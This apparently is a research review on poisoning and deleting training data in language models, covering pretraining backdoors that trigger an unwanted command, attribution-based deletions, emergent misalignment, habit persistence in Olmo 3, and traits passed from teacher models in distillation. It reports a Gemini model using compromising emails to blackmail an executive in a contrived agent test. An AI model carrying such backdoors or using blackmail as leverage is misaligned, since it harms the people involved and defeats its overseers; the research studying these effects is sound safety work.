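Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. The poisoned models never issued the unwanted command on a standard set of 300 command-line prompts, and they issued it in at most 0.06 percent of attempts on versions of the attack prompts without the trigger. Unpoisoned models never issued it, even with the trigger. On general knowledge and reasoning tests after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for the unpoisoned one.

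The content of the poisoned documents also mattered. The table gives results for the more effective of the two kinds the researchers tried. With the other kind, at the same poisoning rate and with the ordinary trigger, the final rate in the largest model was only 3.2 percent over 32 attempts and about 0.1 percent in single attempts. The number of poisoned documents is therefore a poor guide to an attack's strength unless the documents are comparable.

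### Fewer documents, and none of the success

The researchers next trained the 4-billion-parameter model with fewer poisoned documents, using the rare trigger and the same 100 billion tokens. The final success rate over 32 attempts was 0.8 percent with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4 percent with 2,500. In single attempts, the rates were 0.04 and 0.07 percent, the higher of which is roughly 22 unwanted commands in 32,000 attempts.

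These models never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the poison probably had some effect, but it was tiny. The smaller dose worked slightly better than the larger one, which the researchers attribute to chance because they trained only one model at each dose. The paper's summary emphasizes that the attack still works when 0.0005 percent of the corpus is poisoned, but this is true only in the sense that the success rate is above zero. Combining this claim with the 92.7 percent figure would be very misleading, because the two results come from different triggers and the model behind the 92.7 percent figure saw 200 times as many poisoned documents.

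An appendix reports further single runs in which each model trained on a corpus suited to its size (15 billion tokens for the smallest, 40 billion for the middle one and 100 billion for the largest). The next table gives the final success rate over 32 attempts for these runs and the two low-dose runs above. A dash means the researchers reported no run.

| Parameters and trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
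|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, rare | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion, rare | 0.0% | – | 20.8% |
| 4 billion, rare | – | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.6 billion, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 1.7 billion, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| 4 billion, ordinary | 0.0% | – | – |

At the end of training, none of the five models with 250 poisoned documents issued the command in a combined total of about 160,000 attempts at triggered prompts. They had not issued it after supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning either.

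Oddly, the 20.8 percent result came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that saw only 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens. Models of the same size that saw about 500,000 among 100 billion tokens reached at most 9.4 percent with the same trigger. More clean pretraining may have weakened the backdoor in those models, or the 20.8 percent may be a chance result from a single run. Results vary too much between seeds for the table to establish how many documents each model needs.

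The earlier result showed that a few hundred documents can install some behavior during pretraining. These runs rule out the common overstatement that a few hundred can install any behavior and have it persist in the finished assistant. The model here had to issue a particular command rather than just produce gibberish, and it had to do so after a large amount of clean training, in a format it learned only later.

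The attack with 250 documents may have failed because the base model never learned the behavior, or because it learned a weak version that fine-tuning then erased. Tests immediately after pretraining would not settle which, because even models that received the full amount of poisoned data often showed little of the behavior before they learned the chat format.

The documents were also much shorter than those in the gibberish experiment, at about 200 tokens each instead of 1,680. Document length alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because 2,500 of the shorter documents contained about as many tokens as 250 of the longer ones, and none of the four models that received 2,500 had a final rate above 1.4 percent.

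The failures also don't prove that 250 documents could never be enough, because the researchers tried only one set of documents in each configuration, and a better set might work. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, they reported results only for 250 documents, which failed, and about 500,000, which succeeded in nearly all of 32 attempts. The addition number for that behavior, measured after post-training, could lie almost anywhere between the two.

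### Trying to switch a backdoor off

If clean training leaves a backdoor in place, a user might try to suppress it while the model is running. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers, called a direction, to the model's internal computations. A direction built from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not have the trigger for an unknown backdoor. They also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to written answers. *Watch the Weights* (2025) proposes looking for behaviors that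 fine-tuning added to an openly available base model, which does not require the fine-tuning data. This would not isolate a backdoor from pretraining, because the base model would already contain it.

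## Small deletions that do change a model

Deleting the few poisoned documents behind a backdoor can remove it. Small deletions can also change behavior that a model learned from unpoisoned data, provided that few documents support that behavior. The clearest evidence is for very narrow targets, such as the label a model gives to one image. For broader targets, the deletions are larger and the results are harder to interpret.

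### The label of a single image

Researchers first counted the training examples behind individual predictions in image classification. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) used CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training images in ten categories. It defined a test image's "data support" as the smallest set of training images whose removal makes retrained classifiers get that image wrong on average, so the size of this set is the deletion number for a single correct answer.

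To estimate the size of this set, they trained as many as 300,000 classifiers on random halves of the training images and recorded each one's margin on each test image, meaning how strongly it favored the correct category over the alternatives. They then fitted a simple formula, called a datamodel, that predicts the margin from the training images a classifier has seen:

$$
\text{margin}(S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i
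$$

Here *S′* is the set of training images used, and *θᵢ* is the fitted weight of training image *i* for a given test image. The predicted effect of deleting a group of images is the sum of their weights. To flip a prediction, the researchers deleted the images with the largest weights, retrained, and estimated how many they had to delete before the average margin fell below zero.

They did this for 300 random test images. They estimated that removing 250 or fewer training images would flip the prediction for about half of them, and that removing fewer than 40 would flip it for a fifth. For more than 90 percent of the 300, they trained new classifiers without the chosen images and confirmed that the prediction was wrong on average. The best other selection method they tried needed more than 600 deletions to flip a fifth of the test images. A poor ranking can therefore overstate the number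 of deletions needed to flip a prediction by a factor of about 15.

These conditions favored deletion, because each test image had its own list of training images, usually ones that looked like it, and the margin only had to cross zero. Even so, about half of the predictions had an estimated support of more than 250 images. Mislabeling was more powerful than deletion because a mislabeled image actively supports the wrong answer. Mislabeling 35 selected training images was enough to flip half of the test images.

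### Planted facts

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,473 short factual questions with answers. For 20 pairs of terms, such as Microsoft and Google, they replaced the correct term with the other in half of the relevant examples. Each false answer appeared in about 60 examples on average.

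The researchers then collected new questions to which a model gave the planted answer in all five attempts. They ranked the training examples with several attribution methods, deleted the top ten for each term, and retrained. With the best method for each model, the planted answer appeared in 12 percent of responses from Pythia 1B, 10 percent from Llama 3.2 1B and 1 percent from Llama 3.1 8B. The best methods all compared the direction of the examples' gradients. With BM25, a standard search method that looks for shared words, the planted answer appeared in 18, 22 and 27 percent of responses, respectively.

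The experiment did not include a comparison with ten random deletions, so retraining alone may account for part of the drop. This is a bigger concern for the two smaller models, which had learned the false answers poorly and gave them to only 9 and 14 percent of the held-out questions, compared with 44 percent for the largest model. The choice of examples clearly mattered for the largest model, because deletions of the same size left the planted answer in 1 to 33 percent of responses, depending on the selection method.

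Ten deletions had a surprisingly large effect, given that about 50 examples of the same false answer remained. Just as many examples gave the true answer, though, and the largest model already knew most of the facts, since a version fine-tuned without these examples answered 86 percent of the questions correctly. A small deletion may have been enough to shift the model back toward what it had learned in pretraining.

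Jiao and colleagues also tried to delete true facts, using 285 facts with ten supporting examples each. BM25 placed 78 to 87 percent of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient-based method, placed at most 17 percent there. Yet removing the ten examples that LESS ranked highest lowered accuracy more. The retrained models got 29 to 37 percent of the tested facts right, compared with 36 to 49 percent after the BM25 deletions. Apparently, the examples that most affected a model's recall of a fact often didn't state that fact. A developer who deletes every document that mentions a fact could therefore miss other documents that support it.

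### Predicting one passage of text

A model's ability to predict a particular passage can decline gradually, so we can see how the effect grows with the size of the deletion. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) developed a way to store gradients compactly enough to rank millions of training examples. They tested the rankings with GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) and 232,585 blocks of Wikipedia text, each 512 tokens long.

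The researchers picked ten test passages and ranked all the training blocks separately for each. They then deleted either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked blocks and retrained with three random seeds. The table shows the average change in perplexity (higher is worse) on the test passage, compared with training on all the data.

| Blocks deleted | Highest-ranked deleted | Lowest-ranked deleted |
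|---|---|---|
| 128 (0.06 percent) | +0.87 | −0.07 |
| 2,325 (1 percent) | +2.87 | −0.68 |
| 23,258 (10 percent) | +7.87 | −2.65 |
| 58,146 (25 percent) | +13.11 | −4.25 |

Deletion also shortened training, because the model made three passes over whatever data remained. Li and colleagues warn that the changes in the table include this effect. The effect must be tiny for the smallest deletion, which removed about 48 of some 87,000 updates, but the largest removed about 22,000. Deleting the lowest-ranked blocks removed just as many updates and still improved the predictions, so shorter training cannot by itself explain why deleting the highest-ranked blocks made the predictions worse.

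However, the method selected the lowest-ranked blocks as those most likely to hurt predictions of the passage, so removing them should help, which makes them a biased control. Deleting random blocks would give a better estimate of the effect of shorter training, but the experiment did not test this. The exact sizes of the effects are also uncertain because the experiment used only ten passages.

Deleting the top blocks had the most effect per block, but deletions still had an effect after a tenth of the corpus was gone. The first 128 deletions raised perplexity by about 0.007 each on average, and the next 2,200 or so raised it by about 0.0009 each. Single documents had such small effects that the researchers needed 50 training runs per document to measure them on a smaller corpus of 1,024 blocks. Even then, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was only about 0.4, where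 1 would be perfect agreement.

### A skill in the middle of being learned

Removing a whole kind of document can do much more than removing the same amount of random text. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained a model with 152 million parameters from scratch on a mixture that was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats, with an equal number of tokens in each:

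- worked examples, which state a problem in a fixed template and then solve it step by step
- isolated facts, such as 88 × 2 = 176
- the same kind of calculation as a worked example, written in English sentences
- the same kind of calculation, written as computer code

The 200 test problems required adding and then multiplying. The training data included multiplying and then adding, but never the reverse, so the model had to combine the operations in a new way. With the full training data, it eventually solved all 200.

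The deletion experiment started from a saved copy of the model that could solve 17 of the problems. The researchers took 25,600 new blocks of training data, deleted 3,200 of them, and trained it on the rest for eight passes. They repeated this with three random seeds for each kind of deletion.

| Blocks deleted | Problems solved out of 200, average of three runs |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
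| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| English sentences | 144 |
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Web text | 163 |

In all three runs without worked examples, the model ended up solving no problems, not even the 17 it could solve at the start. The runs with random deletions solved between 143 and 155. A smaller model, with 86 million parameters, also fell to zero when the researchers removed worked examples from its arithmetic training, compared with 45 after random deletion.

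Deleting the worked examples may have removed the ability to answer in the right format more than the ability to calculate, because the test problems used the same template as those examples. Lee and colleagues found that their models could solve up to 99 percent of a set of arithmetic problems in a familiar format but no more than 2 percent of the same problems in ordinary English. The drop to 126 after isolated facts were deleted is better evidence about arithmetic itself, since those facts share neither the template nor the chain of two operations with the test problems. Part of that drop could still come from having less arithmetic overall, because deleting any one arithmetic format cut arithmetic's share of the data to 43 percent, while random deletion left it at 50.

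The 3,200 blocks were also a substantial share of the data in this phase, at 12.5 percent. Deleting them had such a large effect because they included every worked example. When the researchers removed scattered sets of 1 percent of the blocks during short stretches of training, the loss on the test problems typically changed by only about 0.1 to 1 percent.

A developer also could not have reused a list of the most important individual blocks. The researchers scored each block by calculating how its weight would affect the test loss through 100 steps of training. For the larger model, these scores predicted the effects of deletion within the same run very well. But when the researchers changed the batch size or the optimizer (the rule for updating parameters), the new rankings of the same blocks barely correlated with the originals. The importance of each format was much more consistent from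 run to run, so for a skill like this one, deleting the worked examples is more reliable than deleting a fixed list of 3,200 blocks.

### A broad trait with a known source

Emergent misalignment is a much broader target, but its source is known. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) used four fine-tuning datasets: extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and incorrect solutions to math problems. In each dataset, half of the examples were bad and half were good examples of the same kind. A language model then graded the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 to 100 for traits such as "evil".

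An influence function computed for one particular response can favor examples that merely share its topic. One response about revenge mentioned identity checks and free speech laws, and the standard method linked it to training examples about legal terms and tax relief. Kowal and colleagues instead measured the behavior as

$$
f_v(x) = v^{\top} a(x)
$$

where *a(x)* is the list of internal activations that the model produces for the text *x* at one layer, and *v* is a direction in those activations that corresponds to the trait. The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The method then ranks training examples by how much they should strengthen the trait rather than a specific sequence of words.

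The researchers deleted the highest-ranked examples and retrained the model, Qwen2.5-7B. The evil score fell substantially for all four datasets, and the new method did better than ordinary influence functions. To check the ranking, they also deleted the lowest-ranked examples, which should raise the score. Training on only the top 10 to 20 percent could make the model considerably more evil than training on the whole dataset, evidently because the good examples had been suppressing the trait. With insecure code, the score was about 1 for the full dataset and roughly ten times as high for the selected examples.

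This setup guaranteed that some deletion would work, because removing the bad half would leave ordinary, harmless fine-tuning data. The task was mainly to tell the two halves apart. A method that only checks how strongly each example activates the trait's direction also often separated them well, and it ran about 20 times faster. It sometimes failed on the math dataset, where the bad examples contain wrong calculations rather than anything that looks evil.

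A test on real training data was less clear-cut. The researchers fine-tuned an earlier Qwen model on OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, about 2 to 3 percent of which are toxic. This raised the model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Keeping only the 5 percent of examples that the lower-compute method rated safest reduced the score to 0.8 without harming the model's ability to follow instructions. This result is useful, but it required deleting 95 percent of the data to lower the score by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The score also tended to rise with the amount of training data, so some of the improvement may have come from training on less data.

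Deleting only part of a known source can also leave a lot of bad behavior behind. In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, then deleted the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most responsible for unsafe answers. After retraining, the two smaller models still gave unsafe answers to 42 and 47 percent of prompts meant to get around their safeguards. Faulty selection doesn't explain this result, because LESS had separated the unsafe examples from the harmless ones perfectly in this test. The remaining unsafe examples may have been enough to cause the behavior, or the models may have given such answers even without any unsafe examples.

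### What the remaining data can still teach

These deletions worked best when the remaining data did not teach the same behavior, and this mattered more than the number of documents deleted. For the planted facts, most of what the models had learned supported a different answer. No other arithmetic format taught the template used in the test, and the good half of each misalignment dataset taught the opposite of the bad half.

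Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no good advice mixed in. About 45 percent of its answers to a set of broader questions were then misaligned, up from less than 5 percent. To test each deletion of training examples, they retrained the model 12 times with different random seeds and data orderings.

Deleting a random 20 percent of the examples made almost no difference. Deleting the 20 percent with the highest influence scores, or 1,180 examples, lowered the misalignment rate only to about 40 percent. Deleting the 20 percent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 percent, so the ranking was informative. But deleting the highest-scoring examples still left 4,720 examples of bad advice, and far fewer were enough to misalign the model. Training on a random 5 percent of the dataset, about 295 examples, produced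 at least as much misalignment as training on all of it. Some sets of that size were much less harmful than others, but even one of the mildest produced a misalignment rate of about 20 percent, at least four times the original model's rate.

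## Deleting the responsible examples from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data

The misalignment in the career advice experiment had a known source. In July 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tried to remove habits that nobody had planted in Olmo 3 by deleting fine-tuning examples. They expected that deleting the 5 or 10 percent of examples most responsible for a habit would usually remove it. For nearly all the habits, this worked no better than deleting random examples.

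### A cheap version of the fine-tuning stage

The fine-tuning set for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples, too many to retrain on for every test, so Rosser and Lee drew a sample of about 25,000 that kept the original proportions of coding, mathematics, conversation and other categories. They left out examples longer than 8,192 tokens and fine-tuned the mid-trained model on the sample with LoRA.

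This fine-tuning produced a rather weak assistant. The model learned to write out its reasoning, mark where the reasoning ends and then answer. It did this cleanly in 98 percent of its responses, compared with 35 percent for the mid-trained model. But a grader considered only 49 percent of its responses usable as an assistant's answers, compared with 98 percent for the published fine-tuned model.

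The researchers looked for habits that were more common after fine-tuning than before, and settled on seven:

- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning politically liberal
- favoring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and steering the user elsewhere

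They ranked all 25,000 examples separately for each habit, using four kinds of attribution method. One was EK-FAC, the gradient-based method described earlier. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that works on a model's internal activations. To train it, they had the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 write some responses that strongly showed the habit and others that strongly avoided it. The probe learned to tell them apart and then scored each training example *x* as

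$$
s(x) = \hat{w}^{\top}\,(h(x) - \mu)
$$

Here *h(x)* is the average of the model's activations on the example, and *μ* is the mean of *h(x)* over the whole training set. *ŵ* is the direction the probe learned for separating the two kinds of response, scaled to length 1. A high score means that the example's activations lie far along this direction, toward responses that show the habit.

An activation-based method, adapted from Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning. An example scored high if fine-tuning had shifted its activations in the same direction as it shifted those for questions that bring out the habit. Finally, a language model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scored every example from −5 to +5. Its instructions were to ignore the topic and look for indirect signs, such as deference or hedging, that an example might encourage the habit.

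For each ranking, Rosser and Lee deleted the top 10 percent (2,500 examples) or the top 25 percent (6,250), retrained from the same mid-trained model, and repeated the 100-question test. As a control, they did the same after deleting an equal number of examples at random. Retraining took most of their time and money, so they could not try every combination.

### A test with 6,000 known bad examples

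The researchers first tested whether their methods could find the examples responsible for a behavior. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. Training on this mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the harmless half alone did not. They then used each method to select 6,000 examples to delete. To measure misalignment, they collected 100 answers to each of eight questions and had GPT-4o grade them.

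The table shows what remained in the training set after each deletion.

| How the examples were chosen | Bad examples left | Harmless examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 6,000 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| At random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| Activation shift | 1,942 | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0.00% |
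| Known source | 0 | 6,000 | 0.00% |

Deleting half of the bad examples at random lowered misalignment by only about a quarter. After the judge's deletions, 163 bad examples remained, but the model gave no misaligned answers. This is surprising because about 295 bad examples caused as much misalignment as 5,900 in the career advice experiment. The two experiments used different data, and the career advice data had no harmless examples mixed in. Here, 5,837 ordinary conversations may have counteracted the few remaining bad examples.

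EK-FAC does not fit the pattern, because it left fewer bad examples than the activation method but led to about twice as many misaligned answers. The bad examples it missed may have been especially harmful, although an influence method should find the most harmful ones first. The difference could also come from chance variation between training runs, since each figure here is a single rate.

The test was also much easier than the task that followed. Half of the training set was bad, all of the bad examples concerned finance, and each method could delete exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. The results show that a probe or a language model judge can separate two very different datasets, but they are weaker evidence that either could find a few dozen influential examples among 25,000.

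### Ordinary habits survive deletion

With the real fine-tuning data, refusal was the only habit that deleting the top 10 percent reduced more than random deletion did. Deleting 25 percent gave much the same result. All four kinds of method, including the judge that had separated the financial advice almost perfectly, failed on most of the habits.

The clearest example is "your feelings are valid". Only about 0.2 percent of the examples, or around 50, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern", and about 300 contain the word "feeling". Rosser and Lee deleted 2,500 examples, and the retrained model validated feelings as often as before. This doesn't quite prove that the 50 examples were irrelevant, because the ranking by attribution score may not have put all of them in the top tenth, which was the part deleted. The judge in particular was told to look past an example's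 topic. A cleaner test would be to search for the phrase and delete every match.

One deletion did seem to work on another habit, citing ethical frameworks. The model did this much less after the researchers removed the examples that the probe had ranked highest for it. But the model also scored like the mid-trained model on every other habit, which showed that the fine-tuning had largely failed to produce an assistant.

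For the habit of presenting both sides, the researchers also deleted progressively more of the examples that the judge had ranked highest. The habit declined, but it declined at least as much when they deleted random examples. The decline evidently came from the reduced amount of fine-tuning rather than the choice of examples. With only 100 questions per habit, though, the researchers could have missed a small advantage for the judge's ranking.

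### Training on coding problems alone

The deletions may have failed only because the attribution methods chose the wrong examples. To avoid relying on a ranking, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the mid-trained model on a single category of data, either coding problems or reasoning and science problems.

Ettinger and colleagues list about 670,000 coding examples (30 percent) and 957,000 mathematics and science examples (42 percent) in the full fine-tuning set. About 4 percent of the set is general conversations from two public collections. Training only on coding problems therefore excludes the conversations from which one would expect an assistant to learn how to comfort someone or discuss politics.

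Most of the habits appeared anyway. A model fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides of a question. It used bold type and validated feelings less than a model given ordinary fine-tuning, and its refusal rate did not increase.

These runs are stronger evidence than the failed deletions. If coding examples alone can produce a habit, and so can reasoning examples alone, no small set within either category is essential. A successful deletion would have to remove enough of both, unless the rest of the data suppresses the habit. For the habit of presenting both sides, the deletion number could therefore be a large part of the fine-tuning set, and even a perfect attribution method would not find a short list to delete.

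The argument is weaker for bold type and feelings because the narrow training produced less of both. Other examples must have contributed to those habits, even though the targeted deletions did not reduce either habit.

### Removing bold type from the data

Bold type is the easiest of these habits to find in a document, because a pair of asterisks marks it. Rosser and Lee removed only the asterisks from the training data. The retrained model used bold type in as large a share of its answers as before.

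A reader of the post challenged this result most directly. The reader tried a quick replication with Anthropic's model Claude and found that removing bold type from the right data reduced bolding, but removing it from the coding examples alone did not. The reader thought the original experiment changed only the coding examples, whereas Rosser and Lee say they changed the training data in general. If the reader is right about the experiment, the model could still have learned to use bold type from the other examples.

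The replication also found a higher rate of bold type before fine-tuning. In the original measurements, 29 percent of answers contained bold type before fine-tuning and 96 percent did afterward. The reader, using a chat format, found it in 69 percent of answers before fine-tuning, which would mean that fine-tuning accounts for much less of the bold type. The reader suggested that different test questions could explain the gap, warned that the replication might contain subtle errors, and asked for the code.

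Until someone settles these differences, the bold type experiment is poor evidence that changing the data can't change the habit. The edit was also very light, since removing asterisks leaves a response's wording and structure unchanged. Luo and colleagues replaced the whole response in each example they selected.

### Why refusal was different

Deleting the examples that the judge or the probe ranked highest for refusal made the model refuse less often, while deleting the same number at random did not. The probe worked about as well as the judge and cost much less.

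Rosser and Lee then tested whether adding highly ranked examples could also install refusal. They added the top 25 percent of examples in the refusal ranking to the coding data, which had not taught the model to refuse. The model trained on this mix did refuse, and more often than one trained on the original sample without the top 10 percent.

The makeup of the fine-tuning set helps explain this. According to Ettinger and colleagues, three safety datasets supply about 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples, or 4 percent. A sample of 25,000 with the same proportions would contain about 1,000 safety examples. Deleting 2,500 examples could remove all of these, and nothing in the coding data would replace them. The add-back test does not show how few examples are enough to install refusal, because the researchers added about 6,250 at once.

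However, a behavior with few obvious examples is not always easy to delete. The sample had even fewer examples about valid feelings, and deleting 2,500 examples did not change that habit. Refusal may have been easier to delete because the model had no other source for it.

Deletion has also reduced another behavior that nobody trained in deliberately. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied harmful answers that Olmo 2, the previous generation, began giving during preference tuning. It ranked the preference data, either deleted the top 30,000 pairs or swapped which response in each pair counted as better, and then repeated the tuning. On 120 test prompts, ranking with a probe reduced harmful answers more than ranking with gradients or a language model judge. Like refusal, this behavior concerns how a model handles harmful requests, and it came from a specific part of post-training.

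### An assistant character from mid-training

Rosser and Lee considered two explanations for the habits that survived. The first is that fine-tuning teaches each habit through weak signals in a great many examples, including coding problems. The second is that the mid-trained model has already learned one or more assistant characters, with their habits, and fine-tuning mainly makes it adopt such a character consistently. If so, any examples that make the model act like an assistant would bring out the whole set of habits. The researchers favored the second explanation.

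Their idea resembles the persona selection model proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2026. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarizes it, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Fine-tuning must do more than this, because *Story Imprinting* also reports that models can pick up arbitrary quirks from fine-tuning on stories, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger, which an existing character is unlikely to have had.

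To test whether the mid-trained model already had these habits, Rosser and Lee made it behave more like an assistant without further training. They began its reasoning with "Okay," as it often does itself when it reasons through an answer. Separately, they graded only the responses that worked as an assistant's answer. If fine-tuning merely brings out an existing character, the mid-trained model should then show the same habits as the fine-tuned one.

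Both changes moved the mid-trained model toward the fine-tuned one on every habit except refusal, which did not increase when the reasoning began with "Okay,". The difference disappeared for some habits, but a gap remained for bold type, valid feelings and refusal, the same three that had been weaker or absent after training on coding problems. Because the two tests are quite different, their agreement is good evidence that the seven habits do not all have the same origin.

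The comparison of usable answers rests on little data, though. On average, only 14.5 percent of the mid-trained model's responses were usable. With 100 questions per habit, the lowest rate, 4 percent, left about four usable answers.

In another test, the researchers took responses in which the published fine-tuned model showed a habit, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had both the fine-tuned and mid-trained models continue from there. For most habits, the mid-trained model continued much as the fine-tuned one did. Valid feelings and refusal were the exceptions, so Rosser and Lee concluded that fine-tuning had really taught these two. The test may exaggerate how much the mid-trained model had learned about the other habits, because the start of the fine-tuned model's answer can make the next sentence easy to guess. For example, an answer that has just laid out one side of an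 argument will naturally turn to the other.

If fine-tuning taught the model to validate feelings, and few examples mention feelings at all, deleting the responsible examples should have removed the behavior, as it did for refusal. Rosser and Lee acknowledge that it did not. Their explanation accounts better for the politically liberal answers than for "your feelings are valid".

### Starting again without mid-training

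OLMo 3 could plausibly have learned an assistant character during mid-training, because the data for that stage included a sample of Tülu 3, an earlier collection of fine-tuning examples. The developers also reused conversation and safety prompts from Tülu 3 in the later fine-tuning set, but had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new responses. Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research, an AI safety lab, commented that much of the mid-training data resembles the final fine-tuning mix. He also said that Nathan Lambert, who formerly led Olmo's post-training, had told him the distinction between the two stages was becoming less clear.

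One of the researchers agreed and said this was why they had repeated some experiments on the earlier pretrained model, which had not been through mid-training. This model gave usable assistant answers only 0.6 percent of the time, and starting its reasoning with "Okay," did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as the mid-trained model received, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same habits.

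Rosser and Lee repeated the deletions for presenting both sides and validating feelings. The deletions worked somewhat better this time, especially the 10 percent deletion for feelings. Training on a single category also reproduced the habits less fully than it had after mid-training. We would expect both changes if mid-training had supplied part of the assistant's character. They also slightly reduce the puzzle about feelings, because mid-training may have supported that habit too.

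But the improvement was modest, and the researchers were still surprised that deletion did so little. If mid-training were the only obstacle, removing it should have made deletion work about as well as it did for refusal. Ordinary web text may already teach a model how assistants talk, or the fine-tuning examples may carry the faint signals described in the first explanation. The rerun can't distinguish between these possibilities. Models that scored lower on a habit also tended to score lower as assistants, so part of the improvement may reflect poorer answers in general.

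Refusal also complicates the idea, because the mid-trained model had probably seen some refusals in response to Tülu 3's safety prompts. Yet it didn't refuse more when the researchers made it act like an assistant, and deleting refusals from the fine-tuning set still worked. Apparently, earlier training protects a behavior from deletion only if it makes the behavior part of how the model answers.

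A more precise test would keep mid-training but remove the instructions and written-out reasoning from its data. Ettinger and colleagues trained such a version while developing Olmo 3, to see how these documents affected general ability. Leaving them out lowered the model's average score on standard tests from 50.7 to 48.8. Fine-tuning a model like this and repeating the deletions would show whether the assistant-like documents make the habits so persistent.

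### Other objections to the experiment

One commenter welcomed the experimental support for the main finding, which they said practitioners already believed informally, but found the title misleading because "data filtering" can also mean removing documents before pretraining. A member of the team agreed that the results do not apply to that practice. Every deletion in the study left the earlier training stages intact, except that the rerun skipped mid-training.

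Another commenter had co-written *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which describes poisoned data whose effect persists after someone removes every example that looks suspicious. The commenter suspected that the two results have the same cause, and that it combines Rosser and Lee's two explanations. On this view, fine-tuning strengthens a character that already exists in the model, and the features that strengthen it are spread across the text in ways that people can't interpret.

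One of the researchers considered this reasonable for the Olmo habits but doubted it for *Phantom Transfer*, where the planted trait can be a fondness for Catholicism. The researcher suspected that a real expert on Catholicism would notice that every document leans slightly in its favor. The disagreement affects what a better attribution method could achieve, because a perceptive enough judge could detect a subtle slant in meaning but not a pattern that means nothing to a reader. In either case, the signal would be in so many documents that deleting a small set would leave most of it.

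The commenter also asked how anyone could prove the hypothesis wrong. The researcher pointed to *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, a study of unusual traits in Gemini that compares fine-tuning data written by different models. A similar comparison could help with the OLMo results, because even the coding examples came from an assistant, and another model, QwQ-32B, had written most of the responses.

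## Traits copied from a teacher model that survive filtering

Developers often create fine-tuning data by having an existing model, the teacher, respond to a set of prompts. They then train a new model, the student, to imitate the responses. This is called distillation. Olmo 3, for example, learned mostly from QwQ-32B's responses. The student picks up the teacher's abilities and sometimes its unwanted behaviors.

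The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found that removing every response that shows an unwanted trait from the student's training data often works poorly. In *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), the team studied three traits of its Gemini models to find out why.

### Doubting the date, blackmail and negative emotion

All three traits appear in Gemini 3 Flash after supervised fine-tuning. The first is doubt about the date. The researchers used 800 prompts to ask the model to summarize documents dated 2026, and counted how often it questioned whether the year was 2026 in its reasoning or answer. The second is blackmail in a highly contrived test, where the model works as an agent with access to a company's email and finds compromising information about an executive. The score is the share of runs in which it uses the information as a threat. The third is negative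 emotion. The researchers repeatedly told the model that it was wrong, and another model rated the emotion in Gemini's replies from 0 to 10.

The researchers compared two complete fine-tuning procedures, Gemini's and Olmo 3's, and exchanged parts between them. The Gemini procedure produces the traits and the Olmo procedure does not, so an exchange that makes a trait appear or disappear helps locate its source. They did not rank individual documents because any large enough part of the data can produce these traits, so deleting a few documents has no effect.

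The experiment started with the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash and 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. These prompts were paired with four sets of responses: the originals from the Olmo data and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, both Chinese models, were included to check that the results did not depend on a peculiarity of the Olmo data.

Gemini 3 Flash still doubted the date and blackmailed after learning from Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses, but neither trait persisted when it learned from the original Olmo responses to the same prompts. The runs with Kimi and GLM fit the same pattern, so whether the traits persisted depended heavily on the responses. Students of teachers with more of a trait generally showed more of it, though the match was loose. The students doubted the date less than their teachers and blackmailed more.

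Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's own fine-tuning prompts with Olmo's. With Olmo's prompts, it made little difference which model had written the responses. The researchers suspect that something in Gemini's fine-tuning set causes the negative emotion, perhaps frustrated responses that only those prompts provoke, but they did not investigate this. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because the Gemini model expressed more negative emotion than the Olmo model after both were fine-tuned on the same Olmo data.

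### Replacing responses where deletion fails

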